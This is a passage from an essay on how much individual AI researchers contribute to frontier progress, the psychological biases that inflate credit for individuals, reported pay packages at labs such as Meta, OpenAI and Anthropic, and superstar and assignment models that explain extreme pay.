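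It is hard to say how much longer others would have taken, but six months to a year is plausible, with three months and two years as the outer limits. DeepSeek had published GRPO, the training method behind R1, in February 2024, seven months before o1, and Google announced in July 2024 that a system trained with reinforcement learning had solved olympiad problems, so both companies were already close. But Reuters had reported on an internal OpenAI project on mathematical reasoning, called Q*, in November 2023. If the central result existed by then, OpenAI was about 14 months ahead of R1, rather than the four months between the releases of o1 and R1.

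All of these estimates are for losing the whole first team. Losing a single member would cause a shorter delay, unless that person had persuaded the others to try. This exception is most likely for the scaling bet, where the missing piece was someone willing to commit the money.

### A delay for the firm and a delay for the field

Suppose five labs are on course to find the same method, the first now and the others in two, five, six and nine months. The researcher behind the first lab's discovery leaves, and without her the lab needs eight months, so it drops from first place to fourth. The field is delayed by only two months, because the second lab then finds the method first. If she had worked at the third lab, her departure would not have delayed the field, though it could still have set her employer back a lot.

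The first lab may lose hundreds of millions of dollars, but much of that may go to a rival. The two companies together lose little, and users wait only two months for a better model. The amount a company would pay to keep someone is therefore a poor guide to what the rest of the world would lose.

The effect of a delay on the field also tends to shrink with time. If a method that doubles efficiency arrives four months late, models are worse than they might have been for those four months. But companies keep buying chips and improving other things in that time, and the new method applies to all of it as soon as it arrives. Only work that had to wait for the method remains delayed. A company that falls behind may not recover this way, because customers who switched to a competitor may not come back.

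AI companies publish much less than Google did in 2017, so a rival often has to make the discovery itself, and the first firm keeps its lead for longer. But the labs hire "from the same small pool of researchers", according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), and people who change jobs take know-how with them. This shortens the lead and means discoveries at different labs are less independent than they look.

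### How many researchers would have to quit

In *notfnofn's shortform*, notfnofn asked other forum users how many technical researchers would have to quit to halve the pace of frontier progress over a year.

One person built a rough model in which a random group of researchers across the whole field quit and nobody was hired to replace them. In this model, the pace of progress would halve only if the number of researchers fell about 15-fold, as if Anthropic went from around 1,000 researchers to 66. With uncertainty included, the median estimate was that 94% would have to leave, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 85% and 99%.

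The figures used earlier give a similar answer. If compute supplies 44% of progress and better methods 56%, halving the total means cutting the contribution of methods from 56 points to 6, or to about a ninth of its size. If the speed at which methods improve is proportional to labour^0.55, as in Greenblatt's formula, that would require losing all but 1.7% of the staff. And if compute supplies more than half of progress, as Mertens and colleagues found, even losing every researcher wouldn't halve the pace. That can't be right, because somebody has to run the clusters. The person who made the estimate said as much and warned against trusting the extreme results.

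But notfnofn had asked a different question, in which you pick the *best* people and the labs can hire replacements. Others who replied thought this number was much smaller. One guessed that a few dozen people account for most of any lab's success and that about 100 at each lab would be very hard to replace. Another said that the top researchers are 10 to 50 times as valuable as the weakest ones in good standing.

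Whether losing 100 researchers could halve overall progress depends on how much researchers differ in what they produce. The AI Futures Project guesses that each standard deviation of skill multiplies a researcher's value by about 1.55. If so, the best 100 researchers in a lab of 1,000 produce about 20% of the total. Losing them without replacement would slow improvement in methods by about 12% and overall progress by 6% or 7%. For the loss to slow overall progress by close to half, the best 100 would have to produce nearly everything. That would require either a far more uneven distribution than the guess implies or critical roles that nobody else could fill.

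The AI Futures Project's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes an imaginary company with the same compute as an ordinary frontier lab but a fifth of the staff, a fiftieth of the working time and no researchers above the median. Anyone who expects this company to do much worse must think that labour matters a lot, but the example changes too many things at once to show the effect of losing the best people.

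The argument that individuals are replaceable assumes that everyone else stays. Each researcher at a lab may be right that a colleague would soon do the same work, but if they all left together, no colleague would remain to do it. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a 2026 proposal, relies on this difference in suggesting that researchers who are worried about AI but feel powerless on their own could sign a collective pledge.

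## Why people overrate individual contributions

The forum users who credited a few dozen people with most of a lab's success were relying on impressions, as nearly everybody does on this subject. Psychologists have found several ways in which such impressions give individuals too much credit. Their experiments took place outside AI labs, mostly with students, married couples, museum visitors and academics. People in AI probably share these biases, but nobody has measured how strong the biases are in that group.

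### Claims about one's own share

In *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution* (1979), Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked 37 married couples about 20 household matters, such as making breakfast. Spouses separately marked their own share of responsibility for each. For 16 of the 20, the two claims added up to more than 100% on average. Vanity can't be the whole explanation, because spouses also took too much of the blame for starting arguments and making a mess. Memory is a likelier cause. People are present for all of their own work but only some of their partner's, and these spouses recalled about 11 examples of their own contributions but only 8 of their partner's. The excess was small, though, with the couples' totals averaging 103% according to Schroeder (2017) in *Who's Really Doing the Work?*.

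Schroeder, Caruso and Epley predicted in *Many hands make overlooked work* (2016) that the shares of work group members claim would add up to more in larger groups, because each member has more of other people's work to overlook. In their cleanest test, they randomly assigned 339 visitors to a Chicago museum to teams of three or six. Each visitor squeezed a handgrip with a built-in counter for a minute, then estimated their percentage share of the team's total. The claims added up to 104% in teams of three and 114% in teams of six. In the teams of six whose members didn't first have to estimate their teammates' shares, they added up to 123%, or about 20% per person, compared with a true average of 17%.

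The evidence from academics is often overstated. *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups* (Caruso, Epley and Bazerman, 2006) reports a survey of academics about their work on 145 papers with three to six authors each. Multiplying each person's claimed share by the number of authors gave an average of 140%, or 123% among people who had first thought about what each coauthor did. Schroeder's article presents the 140% as an impossible total, but Caruso, Epley and Bazerman warn against reading it that way, because first authors, who usually do the most, answered far more often than fourth authors. Adding the average claims of a first, a second and a third author (60%, 38% and 30%) counts each position once and gives 128%. Among people who had first thought about their coauthors, the same sum is 114%.

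Suppose eight authors each claim 25% of a paper. Together they claim 200%. Their true shares must add up to 100%, so the average is 12.5%, and on average the authors credit themselves with twice what they did. All of them could be honest. If n people do equal amounts of work, and each remembers all of her own but only a fraction r of everybody else's, each will claim

1 / (1 + r(n − 1))

With eight authors, a claim of 25% means r is 0.43, so each remembers a bit less than half of what the others did. In a very large team, r is probably much lower. Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models lists more than 3,000 authors. On a team that size, someone who remembered 5% of the others' work would claim about 0.7% of the result, which is 20 times the average share.

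Employers hear such claims one at a time, so if the eight authors apply to eight companies, nobody adds up the total. Asking people to think about their colleagues makes the claims more accurate, but it has a drawback. Among the academics who did so, the more credit they claimed, the less interested they were in working with the same group again (a correlation of −0.40). Among the others there was no significant link. A lab that reminds its best researchers of what their colleagues contributed may also draw their attention to how little some colleagues did.

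### Credit for leaders

People who had no part in the work make a different mistake, giving leaders too much credit or blame for extreme results. James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich named this mistake in *The Romance of Leadership* (1985). They found that the business press paid more attention to a company's leaders when its results were very good or very bad than when they were ordinary. In three experiments, they then gave people an account of a company's results and asked what had caused them. According to Bligh and Schyns's summary in *The Romance Lives On*, people who read about extreme results held the leader more responsible than the staff or outside conditions, which were equally likely causes.

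Later attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. In *An Exploration of Romance of Leadership in Times of Crisis*, Schyns, Vogelgesang Lester and Hammond (2025) reran one of the 1985 experiments with more participants and could not reproduce its result. Their second study did find that people held leaders more responsible for success than for failure, and for unexpected results than for expected ones. In *The Romance of Leadership: Rekindling the Fire*, Hammond, Schyns and colleagues revisited a 1987 experiment in which 111 MBA students rated a company as more profitable and less risky if a fact sheet attributed its results to its leaders. Four new studies found no such effect. So there is fair evidence that people credit leaders for surprising successes, but little that they value a company more highly because of it. This research therefore doesn't show why investors pay so much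 for labs with famous founders.

Ratings of this kind also can't show that people are wrong, since the leader may really have caused the result. *The Illusion of Leadership* (2001) avoids this problem with an experiment in which the true cause, group size, was known. Players did best if they all made the same efficient choice, which small groups almost always manage and large ones rarely do. After two or three rounds, the experimenters picked one player at random to make a speech urging everyone to choose efficiently. The small groups then succeeded and the large groups failed, but players attributed the difference to the quality of the speakers. In a second experiment, players in large groups voted to replace their leader more often than players in small groups, even though voting cost them a little money.

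An AI researcher who takes over a project just as a much larger cluster comes online is in a similar position to the speaker in a small group. The project was likely to go well anyway, but the new lead will get the credit.

Bligh and Schyns report a study in which observers gave a group less credit, and less blame, than an individual for the same events, although the researchers had changed only the label. They also suggest that people romanticise distant leaders more than those they deal with every day, because they can't see the constraints on them. Nobody had tested this idea when they wrote, but if it is right, the public will be especially prone to romanticising AI researchers.

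### The person and the position

The fundamental attribution error is the habit of explaining people's behaviour by their character and neglecting their circumstances. In *The Attribution of Attitudes* (1967), Edward Jones and Victor Harris had students read essays for or against Fidel Castro and then estimate the writer's real opinion on a scale from 10 to 70. Even students who knew the writer had been assigned a side rated the pro-Castro writers at 44 and the anti-Castro writers at 23.

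A 1977 quiz experiment by Lee Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz resembles the case of a researcher in a rich lab. They randomly assigned students to be questioners or contestants. The questioners wrote hard questions on subjects they knew about, and the contestants got about four in ten right. Contestants then rated the questioners' general knowledge at 67 out of 100 and their own at 41. Observers gave the questioners 82 and the contestants 49. Everyone knew that the questioners could answer their own questions, but only the questioners seem to have allowed for this. They rated themselves and the contestants about equally.

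Modesty might explain some of this. *Social roles, social norms, and Self-presentation in the quiz effect* (1996), which repeated the result in Australia, proposes that contestants were being polite. But observers, who had no reason to be modest, rated the questioners highest of all.

An AI researcher's position includes the chips, data, colleagues and unpublished know-how their employer provides. More compute alone raises a model's test scores, so two equally good researchers who have the same idea at different companies can be credited with very different models. Readers of the announcements will tend to conclude that one researcher is better.

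### Credit for the famous

Reputation then affects how people judge the next piece of work. Robert Merton named this the Matthew effect, after a line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), which draws on interviews with Nobel laureates, quotes one as saying that the world "tends to give the credit to already famous people". If a laureate and a student write a paper together, readers remember it as the laureate's.

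Jürgen Huber and colleagues tested whether an author's prominence affects peer review in *Nobel and Novice* (2022). They sent reviewers a finance paper that a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher had written together, showing only one of the names or neither. Sixty-five percent of the reviewers who saw the little-known name recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 23% of those who saw the laureate's.

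At a 2017 computer science conference on web search and data mining, Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin had two reviewers judge each paper with the authors' names visible and two others judge it without the names. Seeing the names raised the odds of a favourable recommendation about 1.6-fold for famous authors and 2.1-fold for authors at leading companies. Both advantages may apply to someone at a well-known AI lab.

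Scientists, including those who benefit, generally think that giving eminent researchers extra credit for similar work misallocates credit. *The role of the Matthew effect in science* (2006) examines why they keep doing it. One reason could be that readers without time to check a result treat the researcher's good record as a sign that the result is sound, which is often sensible. Merton also thought that recognition gives eminent scientists the confidence to take on risky, important problems. If he is right, fame leads to some real differences in achievement, but these shouldn't count as evidence of talent the scientists had from the start.

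### Lucky bets in hindsight

People also find it hard to remember how uncertain a successful decision was. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave students a description of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who didn't know the result put the chance of a British victory at 34%, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57%. In a follow-up, people told to answer as if they didn't know the outcome still couldn't ignore it. For the same reason, the decision to spend heavily on scaling up language models looks much more obvious now than it did in 2019, and the people who made it look more far-sighted.

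Survivorship bias adds to the problem because failed bets drop out of the record. Suppose 100 research leads each try three training runs. Ninety are ordinary, with a 20% chance of success on each run, and ten are exceptional, with a 40% chance. After the first run, 22 leads on average have a success to show, and only four of those are exceptional. Even a lead who succeeds all three times is slightly more likely to be ordinary (0.72 such people on average) than exceptional (0.64), because there are nine times as many ordinary leads. An employer who looks only at the winners can't correct for this without knowing how many people tried.

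While a few OpenAI researchers were working on language models, others were teaching a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2021. The people on that team are much less famous than those who built GPT-3, but there is no obvious reason to think they were less able.

### Stars in the talk about AI

These habits are easy to see in writing about AI researchers. *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, a 2025 piece from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, argued that compute was becoming abundant, that talent was the new bottleneck, and that "star players" were signing contracts like those of professional athletes.

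The comparison with athletes is reasonable for pay, but athletes' contributions to results are easier to judge. Every basketball team has five players on the court, the same ball and the same number of minutes. Statisticians can compare a team's scores with and without a given player, which comes fairly close to measuring what that player adds. A frontier model has hundreds or thousands of contributors, rival teams have very different amounts of equipment, and nobody trains the model again without one of the contributors. Even basketball players argue about credit, and Schroeder mentions that the coach Pat Riley called such quarrels on winning teams "the disease of me".

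Another common claim is that only a few hundred people can train cutting-edge models. Stephen Pimentel's essay for Blaze Media, *Just hundreds of people control Earth's future*, quotes the entrepreneur Naveen Rao's estimate that perhaps "only a couple hundred people in the world" have the expertise. Like the similar figures from a technologist and a headhunter, Rao's estimate is an impression rather than a count.

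The essay also suggests that the Transformer might not have appeared in 2017 without "Vasilii Vaswani and his collaborators". The date may well have depended on them, but the first author's name is Ashish Vaswani, and according to a note in the paper, its eight authors contributed equally and are listed in random order. Pimentel also cites Wernher von Braun, whom the United States brought over from Germany after the war, as an example of how a few minds can change history, but about 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme.

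Many people who emphasize individual talent have something to gain from it. Researchers get better offers if employers believe they are irreplaceable. Recruiters usually earn a percentage of the pay. Founders can raise money on their reputations before they have a product. Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, raised $1 billion in 2024 with about ten employees and no product. Sequoia, one of the investors, cites the company in its essay as one that relies more on talent than on compute. Rao had sold his own start-up, MosaicML, for about $1.3 billion in 2023, or roughly $21 million per employee. A company that has overpaid for a star researcher also has a reason to keep defending the idea that individuals matter so much.

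None of this makes the claims false, and some companies benefit from the opposite story. If people believe that progress depends on compute, Nvidia sells more chips and the companies with the largest clusters look safer to investors.

### Where the credit may be deserved

People inside the labs have much better evidence of who contributed what than newspaper readers do. They may, for example, have watched a colleague find the fault that had stalled a training run for three weeks. Employers can collect a lot of this evidence by asking around before they make an offer, which is probably the best reason to take the high offers seriously. But insiders also overclaim, and even experienced researchers disagree about which ideas are good.

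Individual researchers may matter even if people are biased towards crediting them. In *Errors and Mistakes* (1987), David Funder distinguished errors in laboratory tasks from mistakes in real life, because a habit that misleads people in an artificial setting may serve them well outside it. Experimenters assign the role of questioner in the quiz game at random, but AI companies don't choose their research leads that way, so inferring skill from position is more reasonable at an AI company than in the game.

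Between the 1950s and the 2000s, Americans came to regard chief executives as much more important. Quigley and Hambrick (2015) examined six decades of company results and found that the share of the variation in performance associated with individual chief executives also rose substantially. So the public was at least partly responding to a real change, though a common explanation had been that people romanticized leaders. With this method, however, a run of good luck during one person's tenure looks the same as skill.

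The same habits cause people to underrate other individuals. Schroeder reports that groups of two people with a manager claimed about 120% of the credit between them, compared with 110% for groups of three who all did the work directly, apparently because people overlook those at the edge of a project. In an AI lab, these people would include the engineers who keep a cluster running and the specialists who write and grade training problems. Some of them may be as hard to replace as a well-known research lead. Better data may account for much of the progress credited to algorithms, but few people outside the field could name anyone who selects training data.

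## What AI researchers are offered and paid

People who think a few researchers drive AI progress often cite what companies pay them. But most of the famous figures are for offers, and they come from rivals, recruiters or unnamed sources. They also tend to count the full value of a package, including shares and bonuses that depend on later conditions, so the researcher may end up with much less, or occasionally more.

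### Meta's offers in 2025

Meta released a disappointing model, Llama 4, in the spring of 2025. In June it began hiring for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, worked from a list of names and did some of the recruiting himself.

The $100 million figure comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. On a podcast that month, he said Meta was making "giant offers to a lot of people on our team", with signing bonuses of $100 million and more than that in yearly pay (Lutz, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam*). Altman was not a neutral source, since he was describing a rival's attempts to hire his staff.

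Meta disputed this. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few people in senior roles had received offers of that size, and that the offers combined several kinds of pay. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, also denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus, according to 宁明亮Seerning (2026) in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*. Lucas Beyer, one of the researchers who left OpenAI for Meta, called the signing bonus story fake news. Zuckerberg said that "a lot of the numbers specifically have been inaccurate" but acknowledged paying a premium for the best people, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley*. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the offers were real and thought them cheap compared with the value such people create.

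Altman and Meta disagree mostly about whether to call the offers signing bonuses, which are paid to new employees on arrival. A package worth $100 million in its first year could consist almost entirely of shares. In that case, Altman would be right about the size and Meta would be right that nobody got such a bonus. They also disagree about how many people received these offers, and there is no public count.

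Wired reported a higher figure, up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year for some people. Lutz describes these packages as a mix of salary, signing bonus and shares, which often vested immediately. Stone said reports had misrepresented the size and structure of the packages.

People began leaving OpenAI for Meta within days of Altman's boast that nobody significant had taken Meta's money, according to Kopytoff (2025), in *The first big winners in the race to create AI superintelligence*. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, then told staff that the company was "recalibrating comp", meaning pay. Of eleven recruits whom Meta named that summer, seven had worked at OpenAI. These details don't show what terms the recruits accepted.

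Meta hired Ruoming Pang, who led the team that built Apple's AI models, with a package that Bloomberg put at more than $200 million over several years. Apple declined to match it. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, the offer exceeded the pay of every Apple leader except the chief executive.

The other is Andrew Tulloch, who co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had offered him up to $1.5 billion over at least six years, a total that assumed top bonuses and an exceptional rise in Meta's share price. Meta called the description inaccurate, and Tulloch turned the offer down. He joined Meta a few months later, in October 2025, on terms neither side has disclosed. By September 2026 he was leaving, Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*.

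Later accounts have confused the offer Tulloch refused with the package he accepted. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) mentions a researcher who left Meta after a year and whose package was reportedly worth more than $1 billion, but that figure was for the offer Tulloch refused. The package he accepted may have been larger or smaller, and he probably received only part of it because he stayed for about eleven months.

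### How a package shrinks

Most of the value of a large pay package is usually in shares that vest, meaning the employee receives them in instalments as long as she still works at the company. Some shares may also depend on performance conditions, such as a target for the company's share price. The salary is small compared with the shares. The signing bonus comes early, but she may have to repay it if she leaves soon.

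The new employer may also pay a researcher for the unvested shares she gives up by leaving a successful start-up. She won't move unless somebody replaces them, and this part of the package only restores what she already expected to have.

Suppose a lab offers a researcher $300 million over four years. She has a 20% chance of leaving each year and, for simplicity, gets nothing for a year she doesn't complete. Her chances of completing the first, second, third and fourth years are then 80%, 64%, 51% and 41%. The offer includes a signing bonus, which she must repay if she leaves in the first year, and performance shares, which arrive after the fourth year if she meets a target. She has an even chance of meeting it.

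| Part of the package | Headline value | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Salary of $1 million a year | $4 million | $2.4 million |
| Signing bonus | $36 million | $28.8 million |
| Shares, a quarter vesting each year | $200 million | $118.1 million |
| Performance shares | $60 million | $12.3 million |
| Total | $300 million | about $162 million |

The offer is worth a bit more than half its headline value on average. If the researcher gives up $40 million in shares at her old company, her expected gain from moving is about $122 million. If she leaves on her first anniversary, she leaves with $87 million, or 29% of the headline value.

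If half of the $200 million vested in the first year, as some accounts of Meta's offers suggest, she would have $137 million instead if she left on her first anniversary. Her expected total would rise by only $14 million, to about $176 million. Early vesting therefore adds most to the employer's cost when the researcher leaves soon.

The share price could change the result even more, because companies usually fix the number of shares at the start. If the price halves just after she joins, the $162 million falls to $96 million. If it doubles, the total rises to $292 million, almost the original headline figure. When a report gives only a total, readers can't tell what share price the total is based on.

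Shares in a private lab are also harder to value and sell than Meta's, which employees can sell on the stock exchange once they vest. A private lab's share price comes from its latest funding round, and employees have to wait for someone to offer cash. 宁明亮Seerning points out that salary, options and personal wealth are therefore different sums, and that a person can appear to have a lot of one and have little of another.

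The paper value of shares can change greatly. *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, lists valuations for the company of $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026. Shares worth $1 million at the earlier date would have been worth about $16 million at the later one, minus any dilution from new shares. In February 2026, Anthropic let current and former employees sell $5 billion to $6 billion of shares at a valuation of about $350 billion. Those who sold received cash but missed a near-tripling of the valuation over the next three months. An ordinary engineer who joined early and kept her shares may therefore have gained more than some of the people with famous offers.

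### Pay below the stars

Academic pay is far lower than pay at Meta. A new postdoctoral researcher on the US National Institutes of Health's standard scale earned $62,232 in 2025, and full professors at American universities average somewhat more than $150,000. According to Lutz, research scientists at Meta earned $305,000 to $581,000 in 2025, with a median of about $400,000. The best-paid research engineers there had a salary of $440,000, and shares and bonuses could double or triple that.

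Averages at the leading labs are higher still, according to company accounts, which are much better evidence than reports of offers. In 2025 OpenAI's London company gave its 110 employees £87 million in pay and £168 million in shares. IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026) puts the average at about £2.3 million (roughly $3 million), up from £1.1 million the year before and 58 times the median for full-time workers in Britain.

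This average doesn't describe a typical employee. The staff include people in sales, marketing and government relations, and the highest pay goes to researchers. One person paid £50 million would add about £450,000 to the average in a group of 110. Shares make up two-thirds of the total, so part of the rise since 2024 may come from OpenAI's higher valuation. By Kabir's account, Anthropic's staff cost $106,920 each per month between July and September 2026, or about $1.3 million a year. Its roughly 5,300 staff also include many people who do no research.

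A researcher with the $300 million package would, on paper, get $75 million a year, as much as about 58 average Anthropic employees.

OpenAI also raised pay for people who had received no press coverage. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that the changes included more shares, faster vesting for new employees and retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million.

Pay at Chinese labs is distributed similarly but is lower. 华尔街见闻 describes it as a pyramid. A few people in each company's model team can get more than 100 million yuan a year, or $15 million at the late 2026 rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar. Below them, each large company has 10 to 20 people on more than 10 million yuan ($1.5 million) and a few dozen of the best new graduates on 5 million or more. Ordinary researchers get 2 million to 3 million yuan ($300,000 to $450,000), up from the 1 million that was normal a year earlier.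 Doctoral interns in the most sought-after areas earn up to 6,000 yuan a day, compared with an average of about 10,000 a month two years before.

Recruiters give higher figures. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts pay for core specialists with three to five years of experience at 10 million yuan or more, which in the pyramid is the level of a few stars in each company. According to the article, senior DeepSeek researchers will not consider less than 20 million. The difference may partly be due to timing, since pay jumped after one large company offered triple salaries to engineers at start-ups, but recruiters also deal mostly with the most sought-after people.

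The evidence is weakest for new graduates. In November 2026 the investor Jason Calacanis claimed on a podcast that a new computer science graduate had been offered $40 million in shares over four years. 新智元's *Anthropic开出2.7亿天价疯抢CS本科生！OpenAI迎史上最惨一周* (2026) named Anthropic as the employer, but nobody has confirmed the claim. 宁明亮Seerning is similarly cautious about stories of 8 million yuan for new Chinese graduates, because they come from headhunters and social media posts.

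### Buying a team through a company

Some of the largest sums in the competition to hire AI talent went to companies and their shareholders. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which labels training data. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer and brought some colleagues with him.

Meta's $14.3 billion went to Scale's shareholders, including Wang, and bought a large stake in a working business. Only the amount Meta paid above the stake's value was the price of hiring Wang and his colleagues. If the stake was worth $10 billion, that price was $4.3 billion, and if it was worth the full $14.3 billion, they cost Meta nothing beyond their pay. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth.

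Google's 2024 deal with Character.AI, a chatbot start-up, is closer to a pure purchase of talent. Google paid a reported $2.7 billion, formally for a licence to the company's technology, and rehired its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Shazeer, who wrote the Transformer paper with seven others, reportedly made hundreds of millions of dollars from the deal, but he was selling his share of a company, so the sum is not comparable with a salary.

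Deals like these let a buyer get the people it wants without a full takeover, which regulators might spend months reviewing. They also divide the money unevenly. When a buyer takes only the leaders, the stock options of the ordinary staff who remain may end up worthless, so the price of the deal is a poor guide to what most of the team received.

### Staff cost and compute cost

Even the largest packages look small beside the cost of chips. The S-1 that Anthropic filed for its stock market listing in October 2026 showed that it spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). An amended filing a week later added the third quarter, when the company spent $9.863 billion.

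Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on staff in that quarter, about 10% of its $17.5 billion in operating expenses. Compute made up 56%, almost six times as much as staff.

Two details narrow the gap between compute and staff costs. First, Anthropic matches its employees' donations to charity, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports a $2 billion charge for this. The charge must be separate from the $1.7 billion staff cost because it is larger. Counting it as a cost of employing people lowers the ratio from 5.8 to 2.7. Second, compute was unusually expensive because Anthropic bought $5 billion of it on short-term contracts at higher prices. The ratio could fall as cheaper long-term capacity becomes available, but Anthropic has also promised to pay $69.8 billion in the year from October 2026, mostly for compute and infrastructure, which is about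 ten times its staff cost at the third quarter's rate.

OpenAI's figures are less complete. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's accounts show $34 billion in costs, close to half of which went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power. Some of Microsoft's portion is a share of OpenAI's revenue, not a payment for chips. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's pay in shares for 2025 at about $1.5 million per employee, or $6 billion for around 4,000 people. Staff may therefore account for a larger part of total costs at OpenAI than at Anthropic, even without salaries.

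Meta doesn't publish the cost of its AI researchers, but we can work out what the reported offers would add up to. In January 2026 it told investors to expect capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year, most of it for AI. If fifty researchers each had a $300 million package, paid in full over four years, they would cost $3.75 billion a year, or 3% of the middle of that range. This somewhat understates the researchers' share of annual costs, because chips and buildings last for several years and Meta spreads their cost over that time.

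The ratio also depends on which compute we count. Anthropic's compute bill includes chips that serve customers rather than researchers. If a quarter of the bill went to research, as in the earlier example, research compute cost about $2.5 billion in the third quarter, only 1.5 times the cost of all staff. If half the staff cost was for people who develop models, labour made up about 26% of research spending. Both fractions are guesses, but the result is close to the weight of 0.3 on labour in the production function and much larger than the 10% calculated from the company's total expenses.

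## How small differences in skill become large differences in pay

By Epoch AI's rough estimates, a postdoctoral researcher in AI earns about $50,000 a year and the best-paid people at frontier labs earn more than $30 million, or 600 times as much. Estimated gaps in ability are much smaller. The AI Futures Project, for example, guesses that there is a 3.7-fold gap between the very best researchers and the median. Economists have known for decades how a modest gap in ability can produce an enormous gap in pay, even when employers make no mistakes.

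### The superstar effect

Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) described the superstar effect, which arises when one person's work can reach a huge market and several weaker people can't replace one better person. Epoch AI gives the example of the 2012 Olympic 100 metres, which Usain Bolt won by 0.12 seconds, a little over 1% of the race time. Bolt got far more money and attention than the silver medallist, and no team of slower sprinters could have replaced him. Taylor Swift earned an estimated $60 million to $70 million from Spotify last year, while other very famous singers earned $5 million to $25 million. A recording costs the same to make whether a thousand or a billion people play it, so everybody can listen to the singer they prefer, even if the preference is slight.

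A plumber can fix only one sink at a time, so a slightly better plumber earns only slightly more. In the United States, actors at the 90th percentile of pay earn 4.2 times as much as the median actor, compared with 1.4 times for truck drivers.

There is good evidence that a larger audience raises pay at the top even if talent stays the same. Before television, most entertainers performed for a few hundred people at a time. Early American stations filmed locally, so television reached some cities before others. Koenig's 2023 study, presented in Autor's lecture slides *Superstars and Mediocrities* (2026), found that each new station more than quadrupled the audience of the largest local show and raised the pay of the top 1% of local entertainers by 10% to 15%. The number of jobs for entertainers with middling pay fell.

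That effect was modest, though. Doubling the audience raised top pay by only about 12%. At that rate, a market a hundred times larger would roughly double top pay.

### Reach and substitution in AI

AI researchers seem to have more reach than any singer. Nearly a billion people use ChatGPT, which runs on a handful of models, so one improvement in training can affect all its users. Garicano (2025) argues more broadly in *AI and the Future of Talent* that AI does for judgement what recording did for music, because one good decision can be applied everywhere at once.

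But a lab that reaches a billion users may not earn much from them. A rival lab can often use the same training method, whereas other singers can't sell Taylor Swift's recordings. If a method is worth $200 million a year to a lab and rivals catch up after three months, the lab gains about $50 million. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue in *Three theses on AI value capture* that most of the value may go to other companies, because customers can switch models instantly and labs depend on suppliers with monopoly power.

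Several good researchers can't easily replace an excellent one if chips are scarce and the good ones all have the same ideas, as in the earlier example of a lab with ten experiment slots. The extra staff also need coordinating. But an excellent researcher may add little to a lab that already has several excellent ones.

Perri (2014) points out in *Substitution and superstars* that Rosen's formal model doesn't require substitution. In that model, earnings rise steeply with talent because more talented people produce more output. Reach alone could therefore produce some of the gap.

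AI might strengthen this effect or end it. In one of Garicano's scenarios, autonomous AI with basic knowledge replaces junior staff and makes top experts more valuable. In another, AI reaches expert level and advises everyone, and the experts lose most of their advantage.

### Matching the ablest people to the largest firms

Rosen's conditions explain why the best people can earn so much, but not who hires them or how much they are paid. Economists address those questions with an assignment model, which matches people ranked by ability to firms ranked by size. *The Difference That CEOs Make* (Terviö, 2008) applies one to chief executives. A company needs exactly one, and two mediocre executives can't replace a good one. A slightly better decision is worth more at a bigger company, so the largest company outbids the others for the most able executive, the second-largest hires the second most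 able, and so on.

Each executive's pay has to be just high enough to stop the next company down the ranking from hiring her away. As Autor explains, her pay therefore depends only on the people and companies below her. Terviö found that executives differed little in ability and that most of the variation in their pay came from differences between companies.

Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), solved the model to get a formula for pay:

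w(n) = D × S(n\*)^(β/α) × S(n)^(γ − β/α)

w(n) is the pay of the nth most talented executive, who runs the nth-largest company. S(n) is that company's size, measured by its market value including debt. S(n\*) is the size of a reference company, the 250th-largest, and represents how much other companies can afford to bid. The exponent γ measures how quickly the value of talent grows with company size. If γ is 1, a given executive adds the same percentage to the value of any company. α measures how unequal companies are in size, and β measures how evenly talent is spread among the best executives. D is a constant that depends on how much talent affects earnings and how much executives of adjacent rank differ in talent.

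In data on large American companies, α and γ came out at about 1 and β at about 2/3, which gives

w(n) = D × S(n\*)^(2/3) × S(n)^(1/3)

In any one year, a company eight times as large as another pays its chief executive only twice as much. But if every company becomes eight times as large, pay rises eightfold, because competing companies can also bid more. Between 1980 and 2003, both the value of large American companies and the pay of their chief executives rose about sixfold.

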